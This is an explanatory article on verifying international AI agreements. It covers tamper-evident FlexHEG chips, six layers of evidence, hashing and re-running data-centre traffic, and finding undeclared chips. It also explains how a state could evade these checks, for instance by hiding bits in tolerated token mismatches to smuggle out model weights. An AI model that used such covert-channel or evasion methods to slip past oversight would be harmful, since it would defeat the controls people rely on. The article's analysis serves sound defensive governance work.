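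FlexHEG's sealed box must also withstand an owner who has plenty of time to attack it, but it may not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that devices for a treaty should aim, as nuclear inspections do, to make cheating detectable. A state could probably break into a few chips without getting caught, but a large secret training run needs thousands of chips, and opening that many boxes without leaving a trace would be much harder. Ansari is more worried about a flaw planted at the factory, because it would affect every device at once.

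How much detection is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement between rivals is stable if cheating gives at most a 75% chance of winning the race for AI, because the other side soon notices, if both sides see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and if neither values winning at much more than 1.5 times the agreement. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times as much as the agreement, so a cheat gains almost nothing. A government that valued victory at three times the agreement would still be tempted, however good the hardware was.

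### Six layers of evidence

Another approach avoids relying on any one device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip's own records of its work | Both sides must trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace older chips |
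| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity matches the declared work | The analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | People may lie successfully |
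| Intelligence agencies | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG as a kind of network tap. They want each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that the agreement survives if one fails. Even weak layers would help. If each of the six had a 30% chance of detecting a violation and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. The layers wouldn't be fully independent, since a state that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach its staff for interviews. But even if the whistleblower and interview layers always failed together, the figure would fall only to 83%.

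The three layers that rely on people could start first because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Re-running recorded work

Some researchers argue that rival states don't need a chip they both trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would record everything that enters or leaves an AI data centre and check a sample later:

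1. A gateway on every cable to the outside calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state.
2. The owner keeps the original data.
3. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there repeat the work and check that it produces the recorded output.

The device handles confidential data and reports to a rival, so the owner has reason to worry about leaks. Cankaya and colleagues put an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre, on the outgoing line to give the owner an exact copy of everything the device sends. The owner's computer calculates the same hashes, so the owner would notice any extra data. The splitter has no processor in which to hide anything, and each side relies on its own processors.

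The owner might also try to hide messages in the traffic, for instance in the timing of data packets or in fields that can hold any random number. The gateway evens out the timing and fills those fields with random numbers that both sides generate together.

The inspecting state needs to check relatively few records. If the owner has falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random gives the state a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

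Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest re-running the work in a neutral data centre that the rival states build and guard together. They estimate that devices outside the AI chip could take as little as several months to design and deploy, compared with several years for new features inside the chip. They acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of deploying network devices at scale are unknown. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

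The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but it can't directly stop an owner from running that work inside. Blocking the results is enough if the owner wants to use a model elsewhere. But a secret model could be valuable without leaving, for example by helping to design other models in the same building.

To partly address the problem of trusting a chip, FlexHEG's designers suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. The processors would do the same calculations and settle disagreements by majority vote. This would also avoid reliance on a single supplier, though all three would still need protection inside a box that the owner holds.

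### Can anyone repeat the work exactly?

Re-running work is useful only if it gives the same answer each time, and AI software often doesn't. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it handles at once. A tiny difference can change one word of a reply, and the rest of the text then diverges.

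If inspectors tolerate such mismatches, a dishonest owner can hide data in them. Suppose that once in every hundred tokens, the owner can choose between two plausible tokens without failing the check, which hides one bit each time. A service that produces a billion tokens a day could then smuggle out 1.25 megabytes a day, so smuggling out a 15-gigabyte model would take 33 years. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day could do it in 12 days.

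The owner can solve much of this problem by recording whatever affects the rounding, such as the software version, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. The checking facility can then add the numbers in the same order. The owner must also avoid fast methods in which the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya and colleagues leave exact replay to other researchers, so their design depends on that work succeeding.

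Re-running would also make power readings more useful, because inspectors would know how much power the declared work should need. Under the strictest conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, the share a cheat could hide fell from 116% to 5.9%. On the 50,000-chip site, 5.9% would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so a secret run would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

### Data centres that nobody declared

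None of these devices helps if the secret run takes place on chips that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that detecting such chips is the part of an agreement that would fail first as the permitted amount of computing falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilization, a site of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days.

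Other records leave large gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

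The main reply is that inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. With so few suppliers, inspectors would have to search only for chips that companies had already sold. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. But better training methods could keep old chips dangerous for longer, and would also make smaller hidden sites sufficient.

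A state with its own chip industry could also leave the agreement. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could gradually stockpile chips without guarantee processors. Other members would probably notice new factories, but they couldn't use FlexHEG to stop them.

### Who controls the chip

In 2002 Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the trusted computing of the time "treacherous computing". He objected that the hardware would obey the companies that set its rules instead of the person who bought it. Those companies could, for example, stop a computer from opening certain documents or running a rival's program.

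Similar disputes continue. Some banking apps use Google's attestation service for Android and won't run on phones with independent operating systems, even if the owner chose that system for its security. Nvidia's decision to make its monitoring software compulsory for some cloud companies has raised the same issue for AI chips. Ansari describes a licensing proposal under which a GPU would drop to 1% of its speed when its licence expired. A similar scheme, Intel On Demand, already lets customers pay to unlock features in Intel processors.

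A FlexHEG that enforces rules would do openly what Stallman feared, since it could stop the owner's chip for breaking a rule or missing an update. As safeguards, its designers propose keeping confidential data inside the sealed box and letting the owner decide whether to show anyone the signed results. The design and code would be public, so that anyone could look for hidden functions, and no single government could change the rules.

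But if governments share control and four of five must sign every change, any two can block a change, even an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for minor changes than for major ones. They also discuss a minimum level of service that nobody could switch off, which would protect owners from a total shutdown. However, nobody could fix a security flaw in this permanent part of the system without the owners' cooperation.

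Publishing the code answers only part of Stallman's objection, because the owner could read the code but not change it. Shared control protects governments from one another but does much less for companies and universities, which have no vote even when their own governments do. Ansari also warns that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out smaller competitors.

Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large computing projects, excluding personal computers. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that a reporting-only version would give governments no new power to coerce, and that determined governments can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. But the design allows its rules to change, so if enough governments signed an update, a device that its owner had accepted for reporting could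 begin to enforce rules.
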